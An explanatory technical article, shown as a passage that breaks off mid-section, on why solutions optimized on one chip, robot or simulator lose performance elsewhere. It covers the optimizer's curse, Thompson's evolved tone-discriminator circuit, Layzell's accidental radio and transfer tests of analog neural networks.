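# Solutions that work on only one chip, machine or simulator: causes, detection and prevention

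## What does it mean for a solution to work on only one instance?

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a genetic algorithm, a search that combines and mutates candidate designs, to set the 1,800 configuration bits of one region of a reprogrammable chip. The search ran until the region could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The fittest circuit performed about 7% worse in a different region of the same chip.

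An optimizer is any procedure that produces candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. Genetic algorithms, neural network training and automatic searches for faster programs are all optimizers. The scores often come from a single instance, such as one chip, one robot, one model of graphics processor (GPU) or one release of a simulator. The peculiarities of that instance affect every score, so one cannot tell from the scores alone whether a candidate is good in general or only on that instance. How much performance is lost on the next instance, and what can be done about it, depends on what the solution has come to rely on.

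### Specimens, types, configurations and builds

A *specimen*, or unit, is one physical object, such as a particular chip or robot arm. A *hardware type* is a make and model, such as the Nvidia H100 GPU, of which many specimens exist. A *configuration* is a hardware type together with the number of devices, the batch size (how many inputs the machine processes together), the number format and the software versions, which together determine how a run computes. A *build* is one version of a simulator or other program, with its settings. An *instance* is any specimen, configuration or build on which someone optimizes or runs a solution.

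Write J(s, h) for the performance of solution s on instance h, and h₀ for the instance on which the optimizer did its scoring. The *instance gap* of s is then

gap(s) = J(s, h₀) − average of J(s, h) over the population of instances.

A circuit that scores 1.00 on the chip where it evolved and averages 0.80 over all chips of that type has a gap of 0.20. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) uses almost the same notation for robot controllers, where masses, friction coefficients and time delays describe the instance.

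The gap is meaningful only for a specified population. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a system for running AI models reproducibly, reports that outputs matched bit for bit in 100% of cases between separate machines with the same GPU type, and in 0% of cases between two Nvidia types, the A100 and the H100. So a model developed on one H100 should have no gap in its answers over the population of H100 specimens. It may have one over the population of GPU types, though an output that differs in its last digits is not necessarily worse. Testing on a second H100 would not reveal a gap between GPU types, so it is useful to distinguish dependence on a specimen, on a type or configuration, and on a build. Every copy of a simulator with the same version and settings is the same program, so a solution that depends on the build works for everyone who has that build and can then fail for all of them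 when they upgrade.

An average also does not show how the loss is distributed across units. A gap of 0.10 could mean that all the other units perform a tenth worse, or that nine in ten work fine and one does not work at all. This difference is crucial for a surgical robot, though it hardly matters for a thermostat chip.

### Process variation, and what hides it

No two chips leave the factory identical. The length and width of each transistor and the thickness of its oxide layer vary slightly, and the variation is proportionally larger in smaller transistors. These differences, called *process variation*, affect how quickly a signal crosses a logic gate and how much current leaks through a transistor that is switched off.

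Some of the variation between nominally identical chips is visible in any large computing centre. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ClusterBench*, ran the same program files repeatedly on processors with identical specifications. Each processor's speed stayed within 1% from run to run, while processors of the same type differed by up to 5%. Of two machines that they followed for over a year, one consistently drew slightly more power, had to lower its clock frequency more often, and so ran slower. The spread depends on the workload. On A100 GPUs, speeds varied by nearly 5% when heavy arithmetic pushed the chips to their power limit, but the variation almost vanished on a memory-limited task that left power to spare. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, found a wider spread across five computing centres, 8% on average and 22% at most, with a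 few GPUs 1.5 times slower than the median.

Those are all differences in speed. A set of design rules called the *digital abstraction* keeps the chips' answers from varying in the same way.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) introduces its subject with a system that lacks it, a chain of blocks that should each copy their input voltage to their output. Because of small manufacturing differences, a real block turns V volts into V plus a small error. The result is also a valid voltage, so the next block cannot detect the error and adds its own. In a long chain the errors accumulate, and they differ between physical copies of the chain.

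A digital circuit prevents this by giving up most of the information a voltage could carry. It treats any voltage below a low threshold as 0 and any voltage above a high threshold as 1, and the designer guarantees that no settled signal will lie in the forbidden zone between them. Outputs must also meet tighter limits than inputs. For example, if gates accept anything under 0.3 volts as a 0 but must output less than 0.2 volts for a 0, a disturbance of up to 0.1 volts on the wire does no harm. The next gate outputs a clean 0 again, so errors don't build up from one stage to the next.

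Digital design also needs a rule for timing. Gordon and Bentley explain in *On Evolvable Hardware* that logic gates are high-gain amplifiers, which behave like logic only once their voltages have settled. In most digital designs, a clock makes the rest of the circuit wait until then, and the manufacturer guarantees that the wait is long enough over a stated range of conditions. The design is therefore portable, because a slightly slow chip and a slightly fast one give the same answer at the same tick.

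The guarantee holds up well in practice, even for very large computations. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran language models on different physical GPUs of one type, rented from two cloud companies, with the software and other run conditions fixed, and got bit-identical results. Manufacturers even hide defects. The full A100 chip has 128 processing blocks but ships with 108 active, so a chip with a few bad blocks can still be sold as identical to the rest. On ordinary processors, too, differences follow the type. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that when one program ran on 75 machines, the machines fell into as many as 26 groups, with byte-identical outputs within each group, and the groups divided according to the instructions each processor supports. All this assumes healthy chips. *EigenAI*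 reports outputs that varied because of faulty memory, which its developers dealt with by making sure error correction was switched on.

Outside the digital abstraction, nothing restores the signal. In an analog circuit, the voltage or current represents the number directly, so a resistor that is 3% too large causes an error in the result. Similarly, no threshold rounds off the friction and play in a robot's joints. The abstraction also doesn't hide differences in speed and power consumption, as the computing-centre measurements show, and it doesn't hold when a digital chip is used against its own rules. Thompson's circuit had no clock and many feedback loops, so it was an analog device built out of logic gates. It is therefore reasonable to suspect dependence on a specimen in analog hardware, in machines with moving parts, and wherever the score includes time or energy. If a program running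 on healthy digital hardware gives different answers elsewhere, the type, configuration or build is a more likely cause.

### Three routes to dependence

A solution can exploit a quirk, an effect that the instance happens to have and that the solution needs in order to perform well. Some cells in Thompson's circuit had no wired path to the output, yet performance fell when Thompson held them at constant values. Simulators have quirks too. Gordon and Bentley mention analog circuits that John Koza's group evolved in a circuit simulator but could not build, because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. On an instance without the quirk, the solution may fail completely, and small adjustments may not restore its performance.

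A solution can also be tuned to one unit's values without relying on any unusual effect. Every unit has the same parts, but each part is slightly off in its own way, and the optimizer has picked settings that suit one unit's errors. Analog neural networks are the standard example. They store the strengths of their connections, called weights, as electrical conductances, and a chip's actual conductances deviate from the intended ones, according to Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. Copying the weights to a second chip therefore does not copy the network, which needs at least some further training on the hardware that will run it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton named this *mortal computation*. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes his statement that the learned parameters are "only useful for that specific hardware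 instance". The performance lost in moving a tuned solution to another unit probably grows with the difference between the units, and retuning probably recovers much of it. Such tuning is sometimes deliberate. Gordon and Bentley describe filters for mobile telephones in which an evolutionary search corrects for fabrication differences, so that the maker can use cheaper components.

Finally, a solution may work on only one instance without having any advantage there, because it sits so close to a decision threshold that a tiny difference flips the outcome. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) write an image classifier's decision as F(x; h), a function of the input x and the hardware h. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. If the top two classes are almost tied, a rounding difference between two GPU types can swap them, and the same picture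 gets a different label. Möller and colleagues note that this rarely happens by chance. But the size of the effect doesn't depend on the size of the rounding difference, and a system that makes thousands of decisions in sequence, each depending on the last, has many opportunities for a near tie.

### Why selection produces the gap

Choosing the highest score is enough for any of these routes, even if the optimizer doesn't look for peculiarities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that even when the estimate for each option is unbiased, the estimate for the option selected because its estimate was best is biased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces to Smith and Winkler in 2006.

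Each candidate's score on h₀ is the sum of two parts, a + b. The first, a, is the candidate's average performance over the population of instances, the part that carries over to other instances. The remainder, b, is by definition the candidate's instance gap. Unlike ordinary measurement noise, b does not average out when the same candidate is scored repeatedly on the same chip.

Now suppose a and b are independent and normally distributed across candidates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the optimizer scores 50 candidates on h₀ and keeps the best.

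The sum a + b has standard deviation √2, about 1.414. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.249 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.249 × 1.414 = 3.18. For the share of this that is real there is a simple formula, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives for a true value with independent noise added. It is exact when both parts are normal, as they are here, and can fail badly for other distributions:

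expected share of a = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(b)).

Here the share is one half, so a high a and a high b contribute equally to the winner's 3.18. On a new instance, the contribution from b, about 1.59, is lost.

If the optimizer next scores every candidate on five instances and averages the results, the a part stays the same, but the b part varies between instances, so averaging cuts its variance to one fifth. The standard deviation of the averaged score is √1.2, about 1.095. The winner scores 2.46, and the share of a rises to 1/1.2, or five sixths.

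| Instances per candidate | Winner's score in the search | Part that carries over | Part lost on a fresh instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 2.46 | 2.05 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 2.30 | 2.19 | 0.11 |
| whole population | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |

The winner's score goes down as the solution gets better, so anyone comparing two searches by their reported scores would choose the wrong one. Testing on five instances also takes five times as many measurements. If the optimizer had used those 250 measurements to test 250 candidates on a single instance, the part of the score that carries over would have been about 2.0, nearly as much as with five instances, but the search would have reported a score of 4.0. For the same number of measurements, the main benefit of the extra instances in this example is a more accurate reported score.

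Muratore and colleagues divide the loss into two parts, which helps in reading the table. Someone who could see *a* directly would pick a candidate worth 2.25. The one-instance search reports 3.18, which is 0.93 too high, and they call this excess the *simulation optimization bias*. The candidate it picks is really worth 1.59, and the shortfall of 0.66 from 2.25 is the *optimality gap*. The two parts add up to the instance gap of 1.59.

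The size of b matters most in the calculation. If b has a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the winner loses only about 0.02. The digital abstraction reduces the loss in this way, by pushing the spread of b between healthy specimens to zero for answers, though not for speed. Searching more candidates does not reduce the loss. With 1,000 candidates instead of 50 and one instance, the winner loses 2.29, still half its score.

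### What the example assumes

Part of the result holds without assuming a normal distribution. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias is never negative, because the expected value of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expected values (an application of Jensen's inequality). They also prove that the winner's expected score cannot rise as instances are added. An average over n + 1 instances equals the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave one instance out, and on each smaller average, no candidate can score higher than the best candidate for that average. The proof assumes that the instances are drawn independently from one population.

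That requirement is easy to break, because chips from one production batch may share some of their errors. If the b parts of five such chips have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over them leaves a variance of 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the expected loss is 1.07 instead of 0.41.

The even split depends on the scores being normally distributed. Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution, so a winner's score rarely comes entirely from b. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the discrepancy between a measure and its goal is normal, pushing the measure up weakens its link to the goal only very slowly, whereas a discrepancy with a power-law distribution can make the two negatively correlated. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the true value and the error are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier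 than the true value's, the expected true value falls back to that of an unselected candidate as the required total rises. Quirks are a plausible source of heavy tails in b, since most candidates gain nothing from a quirk and a few gain a great deal. Tuning to many small component errors should produce a distribution closer to normal.

The terms a and b may also not be independent. Settings that suit one chip's errors can hurt performance on other chips, so a high b comes with a lower a. Under the formula above, the true value always rises with the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which the true value rose and then fell, and suggests that either the noise violated the assumptions or some other mechanism was involved.

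Real searches are also iterative, and this probably makes the biggest difference. A genetic algorithm builds each generation from the winners of the last, and neural-network training takes each step from where the previous one ended. As long as h₀ stays the same, candidates inherit b along with a. Suppose that in each of ten rounds the optimizer makes 50 variants of the current winner, that each variant shifts a and b by independent amounts with standard deviation 1, and that the best variant becomes the next parent. Every round adds 1.59 to both a and b. After ten rounds the score is 31.8 and the loss on a fresh instance is 15.9. If the optimizer had instead scored 500 independent candidates once on h₀, the winner's loss would have been about 2.1. These figures exaggerate the effect, because no actual search improves at a constant rate for long. They also leave out a worse case, in which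 the general improvements run out before the local ones and every further gain in score is a gain in b.

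## What did evolved circuits exploit, and did they fail on other chips?

Thompson's circuit lost a fairly small part of its score when tested away from the cells it evolved on. By the reasoning above, the loss could have been large, because the search was iterative and all of its roughly 250,000 measurements took place on the same hundred cells of one chip. Some later circuits did much worse when moved to a new chip, and several hundred others lost nothing.

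### The tone discriminator

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip whose circuit the user sets by loading a string of configuration bits. The XC6216 has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs from its four neighbours and pass a signal straight across from one neighbour to another. Each cell takes 18 bits to configure, so the corner takes 1,800. No string of bits can damage this chip, so the genetic algorithm could try any string. Every candidate ran on the real chip, which researchers call *intrinsic evolution*.

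The task was to hold the output steady at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or a resistor-capacitor timer, but Thompson provided neither. A cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, while the two tones have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to distinguish durations about five orders of magnitude longer than its cells' reaction time, which many people thought was impossible.

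To score a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the 1,800 bits and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An analog integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was proportional to

| k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

where k₁ and k₂ are nearly equal constants. The score is highest when the output sits at one extreme for one tone and at the other extreme for the other tone, and because of the absolute value it doesn't matter which is which. Thompson chose the constants so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants set to 1, small side effects of the integration gave such circuits a little credit, and the search never got past them. Earlier attempts had scored only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and they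 failed. The version that worked gave credit for any small shift in average voltage, whether or not the shift meant anything in terms of 0s and 1s.

The population started as 50 random strings. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. None of the original 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 220 the best one was copying its input to its output, with a ripple on top that was faster than the chip's logic can switch. Around generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 3,500 the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson ended the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks at five seconds per candidate.

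### Cells with no wire to the output

Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. Only about half of the circuit had any wired path to the output. Next, a program clamped randomly chosen cells, holding each one's function output at a constant 0 or 1, and kept each clamp if the score didn't fall. When no more cells could be clamped without lowering the score, 32 unclamped cells remained.

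The exact number of cells that affect the circuit's performance is partly a matter of judgement. Clamping any single cell in one corner of the array changed the score too little to measure, but clamping all of them noticeably lowered it. Thompson judged these cells by eye, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The 32 cells included the ones with no wired path to the output. Clamping one of those in the top-left corner had a small effect, either occasional unwanted pulses or a slight delay before the output switched. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely disrupted the circuit. Its function output led nowhere, but two live signals passed through the cell on their way to other cells. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

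This part of the experiment has changed in the retelling. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular account, says that the circuit had 37 gates, five of them disconnected, and that disabling any one of the five made the chip lose its ability to discriminate. Thompson's paper gives 32 cells and describes a severe effect for only one of the unconnected ones. The popular article also gives magnetic flux as the likely explanation, while Thompson offered two guesses. It is more careful about other chips, saying only that the program did not work reliably on them. A reader's comment below the article makes the stronger claim that the design "only works on one specimen of the chip".

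### Moving it, heating it and cooling it

During the search, the chip's case was at 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 31.2 °C the output stayed at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz, so both tones were well away from the frequencies in between.

Heating or cooling the chip shifts these limits. Thompson heated it with a nearby 60-watt light bulb, and at 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone started dropping to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. Thompson then cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone started jumping to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time. A conventional digital circuit usually behaves identically up to its thermal limit and then fails abruptly, whereas the evolved circuit drifted over a range that *The ‘Evolvable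 Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) called small by conventional standards. Thompson did not find this surprising, because the circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its parts, and resistance, capacitance and switching delays all change with temperature.

Those properties also differ from one piece of silicon to the next, so Thompson loaded the final population of 50 into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The fittest individual's score fell 7% there, but another individual came within 0.1% of perfect, and after 100 more generations the population had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the individual that had been fittest again lost some of its score, and another again worked perfectly.

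A 7% loss is mild under the scoring formula. A perfect circuit's average outputs for the two tones differ by 5 volts, so a 7% loss reduces the difference to about 4.65 volts. Even if the whole loss came from one of the ten bursts, that burst's average voltage would be off by about 1.75 volts and still be on the correct side of 2.5 volts. Someone who averaged the output over each half-second burst would therefore have identified every tone correctly in the new region.

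So the comparison between these two regions did not support the worry that most of a long search's gains might be local. The limit on the score probably helped, because no circuit can do better than a clean 5-volt difference. Once the search reaches that limit, it can gain nothing more from local peculiarities. A circuit with a wide frequency margin can also lose part of that margin without lowering its score.

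Two regions of one chip are a mild test, however, because they were made in the same factory run on the same piece of silicon. For a tougher experiment, Thompson planned to use about ten chips from separate batches, so that they would differ as much as possible, and later did evolve circuits on five chips at once. The original circuit was also tested on a second, nominally identical XC6216 that had not been used in the evolution. In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell, another researcher at Sussex, described its performance there as "degraded". They gave no figure, but nothing in their account suggests that the circuit stopped working entirely.

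### How the circuit timed a pulse

To find out how the circuit worked, the same two researchers first treated its cells as ordinary logic gates and drew the logic diagram. It contains several feedback loops, which digital design allows only if something such as a clock controls when they operate. But when the input is high, gates in the loops cut all but one of them. An AND gate with one input at 0, for example, outputs 0 whatever its other input does, so no signal can circulate through it. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, most of the circuit settles into a fixed state and stays there until the input falls. The remaining loop, which drives the output, is also static.

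The output took its correct value within 200 nanoseconds after the input fell. In each cycle, the input is high for 500 microseconds with the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds with the 10 kHz tone. The circuit therefore responded correctly to how long the input had been high, although no one could detect any activity inside the circuit during that time.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its idle level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time, and saw no change. They also configured two cells as a trap for very short pulses that might be circulating unseen, and it detected none.

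They also couldn't reproduce the effect elsewhere. They simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray capacitances, and it never worked. They then built it from separate chips, using the same kind of switching element as the FPGA's gates and imitating the relative delays, but that didn't work either. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance charges or discharges slowly during the pulse. They had ruled out circulating pulses, gates that linger between 0 and 1, and heating of the chip by its own activity. Some years later, Bird and Layzell still offered only "possibly parasitic capacitance" as the explanation in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002).

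The rest of the mechanism is much better understood. The unidentified slow effect leaves one part of the circuit in a starting state that depends on how long the pulse lasted. When the input falls, that part begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to the starting state. Two other parts convert the difference into a steady output, and a simulation of those two parts behaved correctly. The delays on the connections between the parts are critical. All the cells with no path to the output lie on or next to those connections, and changing the delays in the simulation disturbed the output in much the same way as clamping the cells did. These cells apparently fine-tuned the timing.

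Thompson and Layzell also went back through the run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. Its logic diagram was identical to that of its immediate predecessor, which had not responded. The two differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that the cell did not use. These details don't affect the logic, so the difference in behaviour must have come from the physical layout.

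The slow timing effect is probably a property of the hardware type. It was missing from the simulation and the rebuilt circuit, but it must be present in more than one part of the XC6216, because the circuit kept 93% of its score after relocation. If "degraded" means that the second chip still gave a partly correct output, the effect was present there too. The critical delays, however, vary between individual chips, as expected from process variation. On this reading, the circuit exploits a quirk of the hardware type and is also tuned to one region of one chip. Evolution in the new region would then have needed only to redo the tuning, which is much easier than discovering the mechanism. That would explain why 100 generations were enough there when the original search had needed about 4,100.

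### Oscillators on newer chips

A Bell Labs paper from the same period, *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), reports a similar sensitivity in circuits evolved to oscillate at a given frequency. The search again ran on real FPGAs and found circuits that came close to the target, but their frequencies changed with temperature and from chip to chip. The circuits also produced a harmonic, a multiple of the target frequency, which passed for the target because of how the test sampled the signal.

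Such work then became difficult because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series and other manufacturers kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret. It became possible again when outsiders reverse-engineered the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) used iCE40 chips for one of the few direct tests of whether a circuit evolved on one chip works on another of the same model.

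The first circuit tested was a hand-made oscillator, a long chain of logic blocks that switch one after another, so its frequency depends on how quickly signals pass through the blocks. The same bits, loaded onto four iCE40 chips in the same room, produced frequencies of 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz. The fastest was almost 6% faster than the slowest, close to the 5% spread that Ujeniya and colleagues found among processors with identical specifications. Since no search had shaped the circuit, this spread came from process variation alone, with no selection to make it worse.

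Whitley and colleagues next evolved an oscillator. The search used 96 logic blocks with no clock and ran for 100 generations. A microcontroller counted output pulses for one second, and the score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target frequency and n the count. They then loaded the best circuit onto three other iCE40 chips. Two produced no measurable output. The third oscillated at about 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, although the task was modelled on an earlier Thompson experiment that required about one pulse per millisecond (1 kHz).

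This result is much worse than Thompson's, and a 6% difference in delays cannot explain it directly, because that should change the frequency by only about 6%. The temperature tests suggest an explanation. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped. Normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up. So the original chip could also go silent or run far too fast when its physical properties changed. The evolved circuit probably works only in a narrow range of delays, and the other three chips were outside it.

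The winning circuit's score on its home chip was partly luck. A score of 1 requires a count within one pulse of the target, but the circuit's frequency varied by as much as 100 Hz in either direction. The best score in the population was about 0.25 after 70 generations and rose to 1 within five more, which under this formula means going from four pulses off target to one. That improvement is well within the circuit's noise, and a second measurement on the same chip would probably have erased it. An experimenter who compared the winning score with the score on a new chip would count this loss as part of the instance gap, even though it would have occurred without any change of chip.

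Thompson's own task has also been solved on the iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a tone discriminator evolved with a set-up that tests over 130 times as many configurations per second as previous approaches. The task therefore doesn't require an effect found only in the XC6216. The iCE40, which comes from a different manufacturer, either has an effect similar to the slow one that made the original circuit possible or offers some other way to time a pulse.

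The tools for a proper transfer study now exist. *BitstreamEvolution*, an open-source program for evolving iCE40 circuits, can start a search from a saved population, as repeating Thompson's relocation test on a second chip would require. Researchers also continue to evolve circuits without clocks. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) applies evolutionary search to networks of gates that process a signal before a trained set of output weights extracts the answer.

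### Circuits that used the room

Layzell had found FPGAs frustrating to study because test equipment cannot reach most of their internal parts. The evolvable motherboard was designed to get around this. The experimenter plugs ordinary components into its board of programmable analog switches, and the genetic algorithm sets the switches that connect them.

Bird and Layzell describe an experiment to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, to give the search a starting point. Ten of the twenty runs came within 1% of the target frequency. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the expected stray capacitances did not oscillate. The oscillators had no dedicated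 timing component, so their frequency presumably depended on the exact properties of every part, including the switches.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably when Layzell examined them. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The amplified signals earned credit for output strength, and they were steady enough over each 2-millisecond test to earn credit for frequency too. The motherboard's copper tracks acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch whose resistance of at least 100 million ohms let the circuit respond to very faint signals. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board.

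Other circuits relied on conditions in the laboratory. One batch worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Layzell confirmed this in a simulation, where the circuit worked once a resistor stood in for the oscilloscope. Some oscillators stopped when a colleague unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench, despite good power supplies and heavy filtering. Reloading the configuration restarted them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the software set the switches in the original order. They probably needed electrical charge that this sequence happened to leave behind.

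Testing a second copy of the circuit would not reliably expose a dependence on its surroundings. A copy of the radio on the same bench might well have passed, since the computers would still have been running, while the original board would probably have failed in a different building. A candidate's score includes the effect of everything that stays the same throughout the search, so finding out what a circuit depends on would mean changing the power supply, the measuring instruments and the room as well as the chip. In Layzell's experiments, a good part of the hidden influence came from outside the chip, although *On the Origin of Circuits* and similar accounts present it as a property of the chip.

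### A transistor array whose circuits transferred

The best evidence that evolved hardware need not depend on one particular chip comes from Heidelberg. Like Thompson, Trefzer (2006), in *Evolution of Transistor Circuits*, evolved small circuits directly on a chip, in this case one with 256 configurable transistors. The targets were six types of logic gate and a comparator, a circuit whose output indicates which of two voltages is higher. Trefzer ran each task 50 times with each of two genetic algorithms, then measured the best circuit from every run on three copies of the chip.

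All 600 logic gates performed as well on the two other chips as on the one where they had evolved. The 100 comparators did slightly worse, with an extra error of about 150 to 250 millivolts on a 5-volt scale. Trefzer concluded that the search had not exploited differences in fabrication. This was partly disappointing, because one hope for such experiments had been that evolution would use hidden features of the hardware.

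The circuits depended on the type of chip. When Trefzer simulated the circuits from one of the algorithms, using the transistors and the average resistance of the switches that connect them, 50% to 70% of the logic gates and about half of the comparators failed. Many of the circuits mixed their input signals through the switches before they reached a transistor, which no human designer would do. Such a circuit works only with the switches and input amplifiers of the Heidelberg system, but every copy of the system has these, so the mixing worked on other copies too.

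The thesis also suggests why the gates were so portable. Trefzer drew circuit diagrams for three of the best, a NAND, an AND and an OR. In each, transistors pull one internal point up or down depending on the inputs, and an inverter converts the voltage at that point into a clean 0 or 5 volts. The inverter restores the signal, as the digital abstraction requires of every gate, so small differences in the transistors before it don't affect the output. Nobody told the algorithm to include an inverter, but the score rewarded outputs near 0 or 5 volts and left out the region between 2 and 3 volts, where a gate switches over. The score for the comparators, by contrast, sampled the switching point most densely. The exact position of that point depends on the individual transistors, and the extra error appeared there.

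### What separates the circuits that transferred

| Evolved circuit | Moved to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tone discriminator, XC6216 | another region of the same chip | score about 7% lower |
| Tone discriminator, XC6216 | one other chip | "degraded", no figure |
| Pulse oscillator, iCE40 | three other chips | two silent, one at about 30 kHz |
| 25 kHz oscillator, evolvable motherboard | replacement transistors | frequency up to 30% different |
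| 600 logic gates, Heidelberg array | two other chips | no loss |
| 100 comparators, Heidelberg array | two other chips | 150–250 mV more error |

Circuits generally lost more performance on other chips when the score required more precision. Logic gates lost nothing, since their outputs only had to be clearly high or clearly low. The tone discriminator also had a two-valued output, and the tones it had to separate were far apart, but it needed accurate internal delays to work. The comparators had to switch at an exact voltage. The oscillators lost the most because they had to match an exact frequency with no clock to set it. This pattern would be expected if transfer depends mainly on *margin*, the amount by which a component can vary before the score changes. A task with a wide margin tolerates process variation even if the search uses one chip throughout, without any precautions.

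The comparison is suggestive at best, since the experiments also differ in their chips, algorithms and search lengths. Only Trefzer's gates and comparators evolved on the same hardware with the same algorithms, and they show the expected difference, although it is small.

The small number of chips is a more serious limit. Nobody in the table moved a circuit to more than three new chips. If two chips out of three are silent, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share of all iCE40 chips on which that oscillator would be silent runs from about 9% to 99%. Trefzer's Heidelberg result covers 700 circuits but only three chips, with each circuit moved from one chip to the other two. It is good evidence that hardly any of the circuits were tuned to their home chip in a way that mattered on the others, but much weaker evidence about how often an unusual chip turns up. If one chip in ten were different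 enough to disrupt the gates, two chips picked at random would both work 81% of the time, however many circuits Trefzer tested on them.

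## Can a neural network trained on one analog chip be copied to another?

Copying the settings of an analog neural network to another chip usually reduces its accuracy, by an amount that depends mainly on the training method. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training*, simulated optical chips with manufacturing errors. A network trained to compensate for one chip's defects fell from 95% accuracy to 59% on other chips, while a network trained by a different method lost only two percentage points.

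Trefzer's best logic gates ended in an inverter, which corrected small errors. A layer of an analog network, however, adds up hundreds of slightly wrong products before anything corrects the result.

### How a chip stores a weight

Each output of a neural network layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. In an array of memristors or phase-change memory, each weight is the conductance of a device where two wires cross. The input arrives as a voltage, the device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and the currents that flow into a shared wire add up. The chip stores negative weights on separate devices and subtracts their currents. The array saves energy because the weights don't have to move between memory and processor.

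Other analog chips use different physical quantities. A photonic chip sends light through a mesh of interferometers. Its settings are phase shifts that determine how the light divides at each interferometer. Mixed-signal neuromorphic chips, such as Heidelberg's BrainScaleS, use small transistor circuits to imitate neurons and their connections.

Process variation means the same programmed value gives a different weight on each chip. *Analog Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Detecting Chewing Events* (2022) reports a median accuracy of 90% across 250 simulated copies of a low-power sensor circuit. Mismatch between nominally identical transistors caused most of the spread in accuracy, far more than temperature or supply voltage did.

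Fabrication errors are permanent, but memory devices add errors that vary. Writing a conductance is partly random, so loading the same weights twice onto the same chip gives two different networks. In phase-change devices, the conductance also drifts after writing, quickly at first and then more slowly, and every reading adds new noise. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) combined all these effects in a simulator calibrated to real phase-change hardware. In the simulation, a layer's outputs were off by about 15%, roughly the same error as 4-bit digital arithmetic.

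### The error in one sum

Take one output of a layer with 100 inputs, all equal to 1. Of its weights, 55 are +0.5 and 45 are −0.5, so the correct sum is 5. On a real chip, each weight wᵢ comes out as wᵢ + eᵢ, and the output is

y = Σ (wᵢ + eᵢ)xᵢ = 5 + Σ eᵢ.

If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, a tenth of a weight, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, so the output is typically off by a tenth as well. Independent errors partly cancel, but if every weight on the chip were 0.05 too high, the errors would all add up and the output would be 10 instead of 5.

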